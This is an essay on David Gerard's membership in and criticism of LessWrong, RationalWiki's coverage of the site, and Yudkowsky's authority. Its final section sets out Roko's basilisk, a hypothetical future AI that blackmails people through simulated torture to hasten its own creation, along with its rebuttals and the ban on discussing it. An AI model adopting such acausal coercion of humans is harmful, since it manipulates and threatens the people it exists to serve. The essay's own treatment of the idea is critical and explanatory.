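# David Gerard on LessWrong: from member to critic of the rationalists

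## Gerard, RationalWiki and LessWrong before October 2010

David Gerard is an Australian systems administrator and writer. Most readers know him for two books against cryptocurrency, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017) and *Libra Shrugged* (2020), or for his work on Wikipedia, where he was an administrator from 2004 until he resigned in July 2025. He is among the longest-standing critics of the rationalists, the community that formed around LessWrong, a group blog and forum about rational thinking. He posted there from October 2010 until about 2014.

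### LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to the subject of rationality through artificial intelligence. In July 2000 he founded a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its first tax filing gives its purpose as to "create a friendly, self-improving artificial intelligence," according to the page *LessWrong* on RationalWiki, a wiki whose editors rebut and mock pseudoscience. Yudkowsky at first wanted to create such a machine. He then came to believe that a powerful AI, carelessly built, could destroy humanity, a danger called "AI risk" here, and that someone had to work out how to fit its goals to human values first. Preventing such a catastrophe became MIRI's work, though people often describe it as the institute's original purpose.

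The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the early contributors, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Yudkowsky wrote there for more than two years, and in late 2008 he and Hanson used the blog to debate at length how suddenly a self-improving AI might surpass everything around it. In February 2009 he opened LessWrong, using his old posts as its initial content. Ordinary members could post from early March. They voted posts and comments up or down, using code borrowed from Reddit, and editors promoted the posts they thought best. The LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong* lists the editors' criteria, which include new content, clear argument and popularity.

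Those seed posts included most of what members call the Sequences, a series of essays longer than *The Lord of the Rings* that the community treats as its core reading. Much of it concerns the ways people fool themselves. One example is the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Yudkowsky points out that two people can argue about this for hours while expecting the same things to happen in the forest, because they disagree only about the word "sound". He argues that a belief worth having should rule out some experiences. Other essays explain Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far a piece of evidence ought to shift a probability, and some cover quantum physics and the future of AI.

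The connection between LessWrong's focus on rationality and its interest in AI was contentious from early on. In its 2009 tax filing, the institute described LessWrong as an introduction to cognitive biases for people thinking about philanthropy and about the problems to solve before anyone builds a powerful AI. Many early members came from transhumanist circles, where people hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including death. *Criticisms of The Rationalist Movement*, a page on the rationalists' own AI Alignment Forum, acknowledges that the site drew some of its first users from SL4, a transhumanist mailing list. RationalWiki's editors concluded that LessWrong emphasized rationality to attract people who would otherwise balk at apocalyptic AI. That is a fair reading of the tax filing, but it is harder to reconcile with LessWrong's initial ban on discussing the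 institute and its kind of AI, which Rice's notes also record. In February 2010, Yudkowsky began publishing a Harry Potter fan fiction, which brought in readers who had never heard of the mailing lists.

Gerard's later criticism involves two other movements. Effective altruism tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and shares many members with the rationalists. Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement that grew out of a blog the programmer Curtis Yarvin started in 2007.

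### RationalWiki

RationalWiki grew out of a dispute on Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia. Andy Schlafly, an American lawyer who taught history to home-schooled teenagers, started Conservapedia in late 2006 because he thought Wikipedia had a liberal bias. Conservapedia's entry on the Pleistocene called the epoch "a theorized period of time" and cited evidence for an Earth less than 10,000 years old. According to the Seattle Times' *Conservapedia* (2007), Peter Lipson, a doctor in Michigan, repeatedly tried to tone down the site's claim that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer. Administrators questioned his credentials, shut off the debate and eventually blocked his account. Lipson and several other blocked editors then started RationalWiki in May 2007.

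From there they watched Conservapedia and, by their own admission, vandalised it. The editors soon expanded their targets to pseudoscience, crank ideas, conspiracy theories and fundamentalism in general. They collected what believers had written, answered it point by point, and made fun of it. "It's really a skeptics' wiki," Gerard told LessWrong members in the comments under *RationalWiki's take on LW*, a post by LordSnow (2012), adding that nobody needs to be especially clueful to become a sceptic.

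The most careful criticism of that method from the LessWrong side came in the same thread, from a member called Vladimir_M. He argued that RationalWiki's writers start from the view of mainstream academia, or in politics from that of the respectable centre-left, and treat any serious dissenter as a crackpot or an extremist. He granted that this works well enough for physics. His test case was the wiki's page on pseudoscience, which said that an idea no peer-reviewed journal had published was safely "not science". He replied that peer review in its present form spread only after the Second World War, and that an editor following such a rule could not spot pseudoscience that professors publish in journals. Another member, JoshuaZ, answered that some journals had used independent referees well before then, and that RationalWiki's separate page on peer review listed several of the system's serious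 faults.

Gerard thought that it was mostly American libertarians who saw a bias, and asked for examples from the wiki's better articles. Vladimir_M had chosen his example, the pseudoscience page, from the links at the top of the wiki's front page to avoid picking a weak article, and he seems to have had the stronger argument. A later commenter, gjm, who said he more or less shared RationalWiki's politics, also found a definite slant in it, though he wouldn't have called the site "heavily ideological". The wiki is therefore a reasonable guide to what its editors objected to in LessWrong, but a poor guide to whether those objections were fair.

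### The evidence about Gerard

Gerard's account of his time with the rationalists is spread across forum comments from that period, thousands of wiki edits, and the essays and podcasts he made after he left. He does not seem to have collected it in a single memoir.

Gerard's comments are the best source. He posted more than three thousand on LessWrong under his own name and has rarely asked anyone to delete them. They are dated, and he wrote them without knowing what would happen later. They are harder to take at face value because he was writing for LessWrong's readers, often joking and often trying to keep the peace between two sites he belonged to. In the 2012 thread he assured LessWrong that "RW loves LW really", though few readers would have got that impression from RationalWiki's page about LessWrong.

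Wiki edits also have names and dates attached, but a wiki page is joint work, and an editor who leaves a sentence in place may not have written it or agreed with it. Gerard's later essays and podcasts are good evidence of what he believed when he made them. They are weaker evidence of his motives in 2010, because in them he was arguing against people he had since fallen out with.

The fullest account comes from a writer on the other side of the dispute, TracingWoodgrains, who published a very long article about Gerard in 2024. It draws on interviews with dozens of people, some off the record, and on three decades of archived posts. He tells readers to take it as the view of "a close onlooker" with strong opinions, not of a disinterested observer. When he asked Gerard for comment, Gerard replied that he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time, and that the public records would no doubt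 supply something. The article therefore doesn't include Gerard's response to its charges.

TracingWoodgrains's article is most dependable where it quotes a post or an edit that anyone can look up, and much less dependable on motive. He tells the story as a love affair that went sour, with Gerard as the spurned ex, and much of what he writes about Gerard's feelings is inference. The details of Gerard's early career below come mostly from this article, but TracingWoodgrains had little reason to be unfair about them. He says he came to find Gerard more sympathetic than he had expected.

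### Gerard's work before LessWrong

In the 1990s Gerard campaigned against the Church of Scientology, which was using lawsuits and legal threats to remove criticism from the internet. He wrote polemics, joined demonstrations and kept a large collection of critical material on a server run by Julian Assange. The Church demanded that Assange reveal who was behind the site. Assange has cited those experiences as part of his inspiration for founding WikiLeaks.

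Gerard wanted to make an example of the Church of Scientology so that others would leave the net alone. His case against it had little to do with its theology, and he wrote that "Scientology itself is not important." He also compared the work to cleaning a toilet regularly, a chore that any community has to do for hygiene. TracingWoodgrains sees the same approach in RationalWiki. In both places, Gerard and his allies gathered the documents, kept them online, and saw no need to be polite.

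Gerard was a Wikipedia insider almost from the start. He became an administrator in 2004, with the power to lock pages and block users, and served as the site's volunteer press contact in Britain after moving there. He also helped to shape its rules. Many of his suggestions for handling biographies of living people resemble Wikipedia's current policy. He wrote most of an essay on process, whose central claim is that "instructions are useless to restrain the clueless or malicious", because the clueless won't understand them and the malicious won't care. One of its complaints was that editors were gutting articles by applying the guideline on reliable sources like robots. In these years Gerard distrusted rules that people follow without judgement, and he liked institutions that let outsiders fix things.

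Gerard joined RationalWiki in 2008, a year after it began, and soon became one of its busiest editors. By 2024 he had made more than 30,000 edits there.

### RationalWiki's first page on LessWrong

RationalWiki's page on LessWrong dates from 4 May 2010, according to the revision history that *Timeline of the rationality community* cites. The early text was short and, by the wiki's standards, kind. Under "the good", it said that most of the articles were very interesting, that Yudkowsky's were especially thought-provoking, and that he was smart and "clueful". Under "the bad", it said only "The personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky."

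TracingWoodgrains credits Gerard with building the page and quotes both remarks as his. He puts them before Gerard's first post on LessWrong but gives no exact date, and Rice's timeline doesn't name the page's creator. In the LordSnow thread of May 2012, a commenter said that two LessWrong regulars, Gerard and a user called Tetronian, had written the RationalWiki article. Gerard probably wrote the praise and the complaint together between May and October 2010, while he was still an outsider to LessWrong, but the only source that attributes the exact words to him is TracingWoodgrains, who is hostile to him.

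If the dating is right, Gerard already had his best-known objection to LessWrong before he joined. The page also predates the affair that critics most often bring up against Yudkowsky's authority. On 23 July 2010, eleven weeks after the page appeared, a member called Roko posted the thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk, about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. If the page included the phrase about a personality cult from the first day, the basilisk could not have prompted it.

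Yudkowsky knew of such complaints and answered them in an early post, *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*. He was annoyed that the suspicion spoils ordinary judgement. He had recently voted down a comment by the founder of another forum, Hacker News, because it was wrong, and caught himself marvelling at his own daring. He thought of it as daring only because he had read other people arguing over whether that forum was a cult. He wrote that once people start to wonder whether they are independent of someone, it is hard to get the innocence back. That is a good point about how the accusation affects those who hear it, but it doesn't show that the accusation is false.

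Other evidence is mixed. Members expected newcomers to read an enormous body of work by one man, Yudkowsky, but they also contradicted him in public. The later *LessWrong* page advises readers to look at the comments under the Sequences, which often contain detailed refutations, though it adds that other members often voted these down. Members also joked about his standing. One doctored a slide from one of his talks to rank him well above God, and Yudkowsky apparently had to add a note for RationalWiki's editors, who had taken the picture out of context.

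By March 2021 RationalWiki's page on LessWrong still had sections headed "The good", "The meh" and "The bad", but its verdict had become harsher: "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." The editors were now milder about whether LessWrong was a cult. They attributed the accusation of a personality cult to others, and wrote that the appearance of a cult had faded but the like-mindedness behind it had not. They also praised members for sometimes changing their minds when they met a good argument. The later page is therefore a poor guide to how Gerard saw LessWrong in 2010.

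Gerard later told LessWrong members that they noticed RationalWiki only because hardly anyone else had bothered to write about them. He added that RationalWiki's article on LessWrong was drawing the wiki's editors to the site, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

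## Gerard as a member of LessWrong, 2010 to 2014

Gerard had been watching LessWrong from a distance for some time when his old friend Paul Crowley, already an enthusiastic member, prodded him into posting there. In October 2010 Gerard introduced himself to the site, writing that "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me", or at least productive, though he added that being good for him and being productive might not be the same thing.

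### What he liked

In an early comment, Gerard admitted he had thought LessWrong was "way weirder than it actually turned out to be." He said several times that the really smart people were what attracted him, and that as a place to meet people cleverer than himself, the site put the world of Wikipedia, where he was an administrator, "into the shade". By early 2011 he was writing lists of the benefits he had got from LessWrong.

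He also liked the way members behaved. One comment calls the discussions "pretty much troll-free" and credits the voting. It is very probably his, since its writer mentions in passing what RationalWiki thinks. Members were supposed to vote a comment up if they wanted more like it, whether or not they agreed with it. This suited Gerard, a habitual critic, because a well-phrased complaint could earn votes, and he was pleased to find that his often did.

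Gerard was also disconcerted by the voting when a few lines he had dashed off about RationalWiki scored higher than comments he had worked hard on the day before. Another member suggested that comments that take more work tend to contain longer chains of reasoning, with more steps that readers don't already share, so quick ones look stronger. Gerard thought this sounded a bit too neat. He had reread his careful comments, found them "grammatically contorted by the quest for robust precision", and concluded that he needed to write better.

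According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard read and reread every post in the main section of the site, where members put their more polished work. He later recommended reading all the posts in order from the beginning, not just the Sequences, because the comments come with them. The comments show that early commenters hadn't read all the Sequences either, since Yudkowsky was still writing them.

### Between LessWrong and RationalWiki

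For most of these years Gerard explained each site to the other's readers. He told RationalWiki's readers that LessWrong was their "teetotalling and disapproving older brother", waiting for them to give up drugs and sex and follow it to an Ivy League college. On LessWrong he borrowed the community's phrase about raising the "sanity waterline", the general level of good sense. He said that somebody also had to dredge the swamps and clean up the toxic waste spills, and that RationalWiki did this.

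Gerard wanted members to take the teasing as affection and often seemed disappointed when they didn't. TracingWoodgrains, who has little sympathy for RationalWiki, partly takes his side. He found the wiki's page on LessWrong from this period affectionate in many places, and thought members were so serious that they had trouble accepting a joke.

Gerard advised them to worry less. RationalWiki was "a silly wiki of no import in the wider world", he wrote, and it might not be a good idea to take it seriously merely because it gave them attention. He thought a better question was whether LessWrong was suffering from too little outside feedback. Readers of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story were beginning to arrive, and Gerard asked whether the site should seek publicity and try to get its own Wikipedia article, in place of the redirect he had created in 2010, which led to Yudkowsky's article. He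 compared LessWrong to Wikipedia, whose editors had worked for years with hardly any outside response and then became famous. After all his time inside Wikipedia, he had "no damn idea" whether the early isolation had done them good.

He also expressed his doubts about Wikipedia's methods on LessWrong. He said its editors had evolved their own theory of where knowledge comes from, and that it produced absurdities such as counting newspapers as reliable sources, which would make anyone who had ever been quoted in one laugh in horror. He had shown much the same distrust of mechanical rules in his essay on process.

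Members' complaints about RationalWiki mostly concerned its politics and manners. In the 2012 thread under LordSnow's post, Vladimir_M said that its writers parrot respectable opinion without much understanding, for the thrill of ideological warfare. He considered a political position respectable if one could imagine a *New York Times* columnist arguing it. Gerard denied that the wiki was ideological but conceded that there was "a lot of complete shit there".

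Other members were less sure that the trouble was ideology. Multiheaded pointed out that RationalWiki's article on conservatives named the American pundit Ann Coulter as a prominent one but left out Edmund Burke. He blamed ignorance, since even a moderately smart left-wing fanatic wouldn't have done that. Bugmaster thought the wiki did reasonably well when its editors stuck to pseudoscience and avoided general politics. Another critic, elsewhere, found the wiki about as accurate as Wikipedia but odd in its choice of facts. Its article on charity included figures on how much members of various religions gave, a dig at Christianity and a comparison of the United States with Sweden, but nothing on whether charity does any good.

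Yudkowsky gave Gerard a long and constructive critique of RationalWiki's article on cold fusion, saying that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen." Gerard sometimes lost his temper. He was once furious when Yudkowsky deleted another user's comment as trolling, but he began and ended his complaint by saying that he did like LessWrong. Yudkowsky said that Gerard was often critical of the site but was not a troll.

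### His complaints as a member

A footnote on RationalWiki's page about LessWrong translated the phrase "You should try reading the sequences" as an obscenity. One member thought this was incorrect and annoying on purpose. The reply, in which the writer stands by the line as "my opinion" and which is therefore almost certainly Gerard's, was that telling people to read a million words of philosophy before they talk to you amounts to a very rude dismissal. (The million was a rough estimate, and he asked whether anyone had counted.)

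Several members partly agreed. One compared the advice to the "Courtier's Reply", a sceptics' term for dismissing a critic because he hasn't studied the literature. Another answered that some simple questions do have long answers. When he had asked about personal identity in LessWrong's chat channel, someone had sent him to one of the Sequences. It didn't persuade him, but he found it more useful than an immediate argument would have been. Such a referral works for someone who wants to learn, but it is a weaker answer to someone who has an objection, as Gerard usually did.

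He had a related complaint about artificial intelligence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most admired writers on the site, had said that a flood of posts made no sense to newcomers who didn't already share their assumptions. Gerard agreed, saying that the posts "require you believe in [their] particular formulation of transhuman singulitarianism", which is roughly the expectation that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform everything. This was much milder than what he later said about AI risk. He was complaining about how the site treated newcomers, and someone who thought the danger was real, as Alexander did, could make the same complaint.

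Cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, bothered Gerard more. Many rationalists took it seriously, but he thought it absurd. He talked it over with Crowley in a pub, and they decided that he wouldn't sign up for it unless it became socially normal. From this Gerard concluded that rationalists who believed in cryonics should be working to make it normal. He added that he was extremely conservative about changing his mind or taking up new ideas.

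The admission is unusually candid for a sceptic, because he concedes that some of his resistance had to do with what other people would think and not with the evidence. It also lends some support to Vladimir_M's view of RationalWiki's editors. On the other hand, Yudkowsky didn't regard cryonics as settled either. In a passage another member quoted in LordSnow's thread, he listed a few questions whose correct answers he thought were as certain as an answer can be, among them atheism and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. He left cryonics off because it depends partly on guesses about society and on values.

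Gerard's political complaint started from the slogan "Politics is the mind-killer", the title of a Yudkowsky essay warning that people reason badly once a question becomes a contest between political sides. Members often used the phrase to steer discussion away from politics. Gerard thought this protected the politics that members already had, which he saw as libertarian, since nobody could challenge an assumption without seeming to drag politics in. This is a fair criticism of any group with such a rule, but the members may not have been as libertarian as he believed. At least one of the people who argued with him about RationalWiki in 2012, Multiheaded, jeered at the neoreactionaries.

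A few years later, after Gerard had gone, a member called TheAncientGeek asked in the same thread whether LessWrong was supposed to be free of ideology, and suggested that it might look as strangely ideological to RationalWiki's readers as RationalWiki did to LessWrong's members. Another member, Vaniver, replied that LessWrong's ideology was something like the belief that having accurate beliefs is tremendously important, and that this matched the usual political camps in bizarre ways.

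In the same thread in 2012, Gerard came across the neoreactionary ideas that he would later spend years attacking. J_Taylor had alluded to a theory of Mencius Moldbug, the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, that American liberalism descends from Puritanism. Gerard didn't recognise the reference. He said that life was too short to read Moldbug, but read some anyway when J_Taylor gave him a link. "I'm sure Moldbug can write clearly and concisely, and one day he will," he wrote. He objected that Moldbug treated resemblances between modern liberals and old Calvinists as proof that one came from the other, when similar attitudes recur in history without any line of descent because human minds are much alike. Gerard compared this to a bad literary critic finding the Second World War in *Moby-Dick*. At this point he thought neoreaction was long-winded and wrong, but nothing in his comments suggests that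 it alarmed him.

He reacted much more strongly to talk of race and IQ, which a few members raised from time to time. It repelled him, and after somebody discussed it at an in-person meetup, he decided not to go to another. He didn't object to the idea that intelligence is partly inherited, and on LessWrong he encouraged men to donate sperm, partly to "add a human of higher intelligence to the population." But he couldn't stand the step from individuals to races, which LessWrong members disagreed about. One of Vladimir_M's complaints about RationalWiki's page on pseudoscience was that it included *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book on intelligence and class that is notorious for its treatment of race. Vladimir_M said that a Harvard professor had co-written it and that the wiki's editors had listed it because they found its conclusions unpalatable.

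### The cooling of 2013 and 2014

Through much of 2013 Gerard still had civil conversations with rationalists, including Yudkowsky, and occasionally recommended Scott Alexander's writing. But he was also spending more time on Roko's basilisk, and from early that year he repeatedly edited a RationalWiki article about it. That summer he commiserated with another unhappy user about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on LessWrong. He repeated his old objection to the slogan about politics, much more angrily than before, complaining that members assumed these were fine positions to hold and that only disagreement with them counted as mind-killing.

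A couple of weeks later he was in serious trouble on Wikipedia. In August 2013 Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who had leaked classified documents to WikiLeaks, announced that she was a woman. An editor promptly changed the title of her Wikipedia article, others changed it back, and Gerard locked the page so that only administrators could edit it. The site's Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes among editors, formally admonished him and barred him from using his administrator powers on pages about transgender issues. It also banned his close friend Elizabeth Sandifer, who had published details about the real-life identity of an editor on the other side. At the end of the year Gerard stood for election to the committee, accusing it of "strange and disturbing decisions".

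By early 2014 Gerard was telling LessWrong's members that he found much of the site "utterly offputting and repellent." He had begun to connect LessWrong with neoreaction, though for a time he granted that the connection was only incidental.

Yet Gerard was still an active and helpful member. Around then he volunteered to answer other members' questions, saying, "I am not interesting, but I've been here a few years." Someone asked him to "steelman" (the community's word for putting an opponent's case in its strongest form) the regulars' disdain for RationalWiki. Gerard said he doubted that he could, since neither site was a monolith and some people belonged to both. He guessed that LessWrong members resented RationalWiki's use of the word "rational", which they thought of as theirs.

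He admitted that the wiki had too few people who could write, that nobody ran it, and that much of it wasn't fit to show to outsiders. Still, its popularity surprised him. It ranked about 21,000th among the world's websites, and its fundraisers finished almost at once because it cost only a couple of thousand dollars a year to run. He thought it did more good than harm, and he told members they were wasting their time if they worried about what its editors thought of LessWrong.

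Another member answered the question unprompted, writing that RationalWiki's editors confused being rational with supporting whatever they took to be the official scientific position, whereas LessWrong held contrarian views on matters such as cryonics and the singularity. Somebody else replied that this member's real grievance was RationalWiki's intolerance of "race realism", the name that believers in innate racial differences use for their view. Gerard's own answers in the thread are friendly and, taken alone, give little sign that he was leaving LessWrong.

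He also told one questioner that he wasn't sure LessWrong had ever been easy for beginners, since for a long time the main section was the only place to post and it was very scary to write for. In March 2014, when some members wanted a Wikipedia article about the site, he warned them, "Having a Wikipedia article is a curse." He had once suggested the idea himself. He stopped participating regularly that year.

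### Explanations of his turn

TracingWoodgrains traces the change to events that had little to do with LessWrong. As he tells it, Gerard had given twenty years to an internet of clever, irreverent, broadly left-libertarian people, and that internet was breaking up as ordinary users arrived with different standards. The activist Aaron Swartz killed himself in January 2013 while facing prosecution for downloading academic articles, and Gerard wrote bitterly on his blog about how much the authorities hated the internet. In the Manning dispute that followed, Gerard thought Wikipedia's committee put procedure ahead of decency. A new online right was also growing, and Gerard encountered it on LessWrong, where members generally heard an idea out before dismissing it. TracingWoodgrains writes that Gerard therefore "saw the whole story through the lens of LessWrong" and made the site his scapegoat.

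When the article appeared on LessWrong in 2024, several readers objected to this part. Their objections are more credible because they had no reason to go easy on Gerard. One, mike_hawke, accepted the documented facts but was uncomfortable with the account of Gerard's psychology, and felt that the style encouraged him to suspend disbelief for the sake of a clean story. He pointed out that a death in the family, or trouble with friends or at work, could have mattered more than anything on the internet and would have left no trace in the archives.

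TracingWoodgrains answered that he had marked such passages as his own impression, that he had reviewed thousands of Gerard's comments, and that there is nothing wrong with telling a true story well. Another reader said this missed the point, because the objection was not to good prose but to how little reason the article gave readers to believe its interpretation, however confident its writer might be. One reader had dealt with Gerard on Tumblr between about 2016 and 2018 and found him one of the most baffling people he had ever met online. He had hoped the article would explain Gerard, but he finished it as mystified as before. The claims about Gerard's feelings seemed to him to come out of nowhere, when they should have summed up the details around them. TracingWoodgrains took this as good feedback and said he would think it over.

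The readers were right about the gap, and the dates make it wider. TracingWoodgrains writes that Gerard's comments became less warm after the Manning dispute, but two of the clearest signs of cooling, the work on the basilisk article and the remark about racists and sexists, came before it. Near the end, TracingWoodgrains acknowledges that the change may have started earlier. Gerard already had most of his 2014 objections to LessWrong in 2011 or 2012, when he was enjoying himself there.

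A simpler explanation is that Gerard had always found parts of the site hard to bear, and the parts he liked stopped making up for them. A footnote in TracingWoodgrains's article gives some evidence for this. Someone on LessWrong had gone through a long backlog of Gerard's comments and downvoted them, which frustrated him greatly. He had come to like the site partly because its voting rewarded good criticism, so this must have spoiled much of its appeal. It doesn't explain why he was still attacking the rationalists years after he had stopped posting there. The story about the internet explains that better.

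## Roko's basilisk and the dispute over Yudkowsky's authority

Gerard came to talk about one LessWrong post more than any other. Roko, then a prolific and well-respected member, published it in July 2010, and Yudkowsky deleted it within hours. Gerard introduced himself to the site about three months later, so the affair can't have ended an earlier enthusiasm for it. He knew the story throughout the years he enjoyed the site.

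### The argument

Roko started from the friendly AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build, which Yudkowsky had proposed should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI might save many of them, so it would have reason to want people to build it as early as possible. Roko asked what it might do to those who had understood this and hadn't helped enough.

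The machine couldn't reach into the past, but if it were powerful enough, it might work out what someone who died long ago had been like, run a simulation of that person, and punish the simulation. Most people wouldn't worry much about a threat to torture a copy of them after their death. Yudkowsky, however, had argued in the Sequences that a person is a pattern of information and that a faithful copy is as much you as the original, which would make a threat to the copy a threat to you.

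It still isn't obvious why the machine would punish anyone, since by then people would already have given their money or kept it. To explain this, Roko relied on Yudkowsky's work in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under the standard theory, causal decision theory, a player should defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. This applies even when playing against an exact copy, who is bound to make the same choice, so the two copies get $1 each. Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, takes the link between the two choices into account, so the copies cooperate, although neither can affect the other.

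Roko saw that a future machine might use the same link to threaten someone in the present. If Alice, who lives now, knows exactly how Bob, the future machine, makes decisions, she knows whether he would punish her for not helping, and this can change what she does before he exists. If Bob reasoned causally, he would see that punishing her afterwards achieves nothing, and Alice, foreseeing this, would ignore him. If he reasons in Yudkowsky's way, he may carry out the threat, because only a machine that would carry it out could have influenced her. LessWrong members use the term "acausal trade" for a bargain between parties who never communicate.

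Roko concluded that a friendly AI might have committed itself to punishing "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" but gave less than everything they could spare. People who had never heard of the problem were safe, so reading about it supposedly put readers in danger. "Basilisk" comes from a 1988 story by David Langford about an image that harms anyone who looks at it.

As a way out, Roko also suggested buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to donate the winnings. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, some version of you wins, so the resolution is enough to keep your side of the bargain. When somebody asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

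People often describe the post as an attempt to frighten readers into donating. Roko meant it as an objection to Yudkowsky's design. If extrapolated volition could lead a friendly AI to torture its own supporters, then nobody should build one that way. When a commenter pointed out that such threats would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. (Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong member who wrote about the affair in 2015, gives the commenter's name only as Gerard. If he meant David Gerard, then Gerard was commenting a few months before he introduced himself.)

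The argument fails in several places. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blogger's guide for outsiders, identifies at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong would recognise. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* has a longer list. Alice would have to understand a mind far beyond her own, and Bob would have to reconstruct her from information that no longer exists. He would also need to have no better use for his resources. If she ignores threats of this kind, he has no reason to make them. It is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people for giving in. This is also the usual objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case there is a hell. Roko accepted the comparison with Pascal's wager in 2020.

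### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't usually talk like this but would make an exception, then wrote, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told Roko, in capitals, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might be considering blackmail, because only that could give them a motive to go through with it. He added that the right policy was obviously to ignore all such blackmail, and that he was banning the post partly because it might give people "horrible nightmares". Roko had mentioned that somebody at the institute was already having them. In a later notice, Yudkowsky said that the post had done psychological damage to some readers, and that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case."

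Roko left and deleted everything he had written on the site. He came back briefly that December to say he wished he had never found the link that first got him thinking about transhumanism.

The ban on discussing the idea lasted until October 2015 and worked very badly. Members alluded to the subject in code and moderators deleted their comments, which made outsiders curious. In December 2010 a member called waitingforgodel announced, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*, a plan to retaliate for every deletion by lobbying conservatives for a law that would make a dangerous AI slightly more likely. The member put the resulting increase in the risk of human extinction at 0.0001 per cent. Others calculated that, on this figure, each deleted comment would kill about 6,790 people on average, but Yudkowsky didn't give in to the threat.

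The deletions also hid the many refutations in the thread under Roko's post. RationalWiki's editors say that frightened LessWrong readers began emailing them for help because theirs was about the only site that discussed the idea, and that they wrote a separate article in response. One member in waitingforgodel's thread had not taken the post seriously at first, but became distressed after seeing that Yudkowsky had censored it and that other people were so worried. The member attributed much of the distress to existing anxiety and depression, but in that case at least, the secrecy seems to have done more harm than the post.

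### What Gerard made of it

Soon after the deletion, Gerard called it "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that it would be in every history of the site forever. He doesn't seem to have been alarmed. In the December thread, a member who had not read the post said he was pleased that Yudkowsky, whom he considered a better decision theorist than himself, had removed it. He asked Gerard whether this set off any "cultishness flags". The reply, very probably Gerard's, was "Not really." In another comment, apparently the same person warned that everyone thinks they are too clever to fall for a cult. The writer had read the forbidden idea, thought it "just really silly", and had already forgotten the details.

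By 2013 Gerard found the subject much more interesting, and over the years he returned to RationalWiki's article hundreds of times. His friend Elizabeth Sandifer calls him its primary author in *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a 2016 Eruditorum Press post defending her then-forthcoming book, *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. While the ban lasted, the article was the main public source on the affair, so Gerard was helping to make his own prediction come true. Slate covered the basilisk in July 2014, and the webcomic xkcd joked about it that November. In 2020, *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* still referred readers to RationalWiki as "the definitive source on the subject".

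Gerard and his fellow editors used the episode to criticise the way rationalists reason. They conceded that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk, but wrote that "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it." If steps that a community finds reasonable lead to torture by a benevolent machine, perhaps the community should trust such steps less. The editors particularly disliked the habit of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Their example was a claim in a talk that each dollar given to the institute would save about eight lives. Anna Salamon said in 2014 that the question seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and that she wouldn't call any particular calculation robust.

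This is a fair argument, and Roko had used the basilisk in a similar way, as a reason to reject one of the premises. But it does little to weaken the case for AI risk. Someone can worry that a careless AI would destroy humanity as a side effect without believing anything about simulated copies or acausal trade. Several of the article's rebuttals also come from Yudkowsky, including his point that each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable, and his advice to ignore acausal blackmail. A member who had absorbed the Sequences had the means to reject the basilisk, and most seem to have done so.

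Gerard also used the episode as evidence that members deferred to Yudkowsky. The early page about LessWrong had complained of a personality cult without giving an example, and the episode provided one. *Roko's basilisk* points out that members posted silly extrapolations of the site's ideas all the time, and other members voted them down and forgot them. This time the "founder and patriarch" stepped in, and nobody could discuss the matter openly on the site for five years.

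### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered at length on Reddit, mostly in 2014. He put the chance of a friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped it at roughly zero, and added, "nor did I ever say otherwise." He said that if he had expected a design to behave like that, he would have built a different one. He also argued that a blackmailing AI would much prefer that you believe the threat without it having to use any resources to carry it out, and that nobody on Earth has the detailed knowledge of its workings needed to be sure it wasn't bluffing.

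Yudkowsky said he had deleted the post because he was afraid that "some unknown variant of it might" be a real hazard. He reasoned that no version of the idea could do a reader any good, so even a small chance of harm justified keeping it off the site. He was also shocked that Roko had promptly published an idea that Roko thought would get people tortured for having it. Yudkowsky admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and had failed to make clear that he thought Roko was wrong. He called removing the post "a huge mistake".

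His comments from 2010 mostly support this. He was already saying that the answer to such blackmail was to ignore it, and he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But he had also told Roko that thinking about the subject in detail was what would give an AI its motive, and "hopefully" is a weak word for something he considered obviously false. Readers at the time had good reason to think he believed in the danger, and he did think a danger of that general kind was possible. Jiro, a member who commented in *Todays xkcd*, the LessWrong thread about the November 2014 cartoon, thought people kept missing that Yudkowsky had rejected the version that caused the trouble but still held that related ideas might not be safe to discuss.

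In August 2014, Gerard joined one of the Reddit discussions to argue with Yudkowsky, who had been complaining that RationalWiki "hates hates hates LessWrong" and that nothing he said would stop people from caricaturing him. Yudkowsky accused Gerard of a systematic pattern of malicious lying and pleaded with readers not to take Gerard's word for things. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard listened politely and went back to editing.

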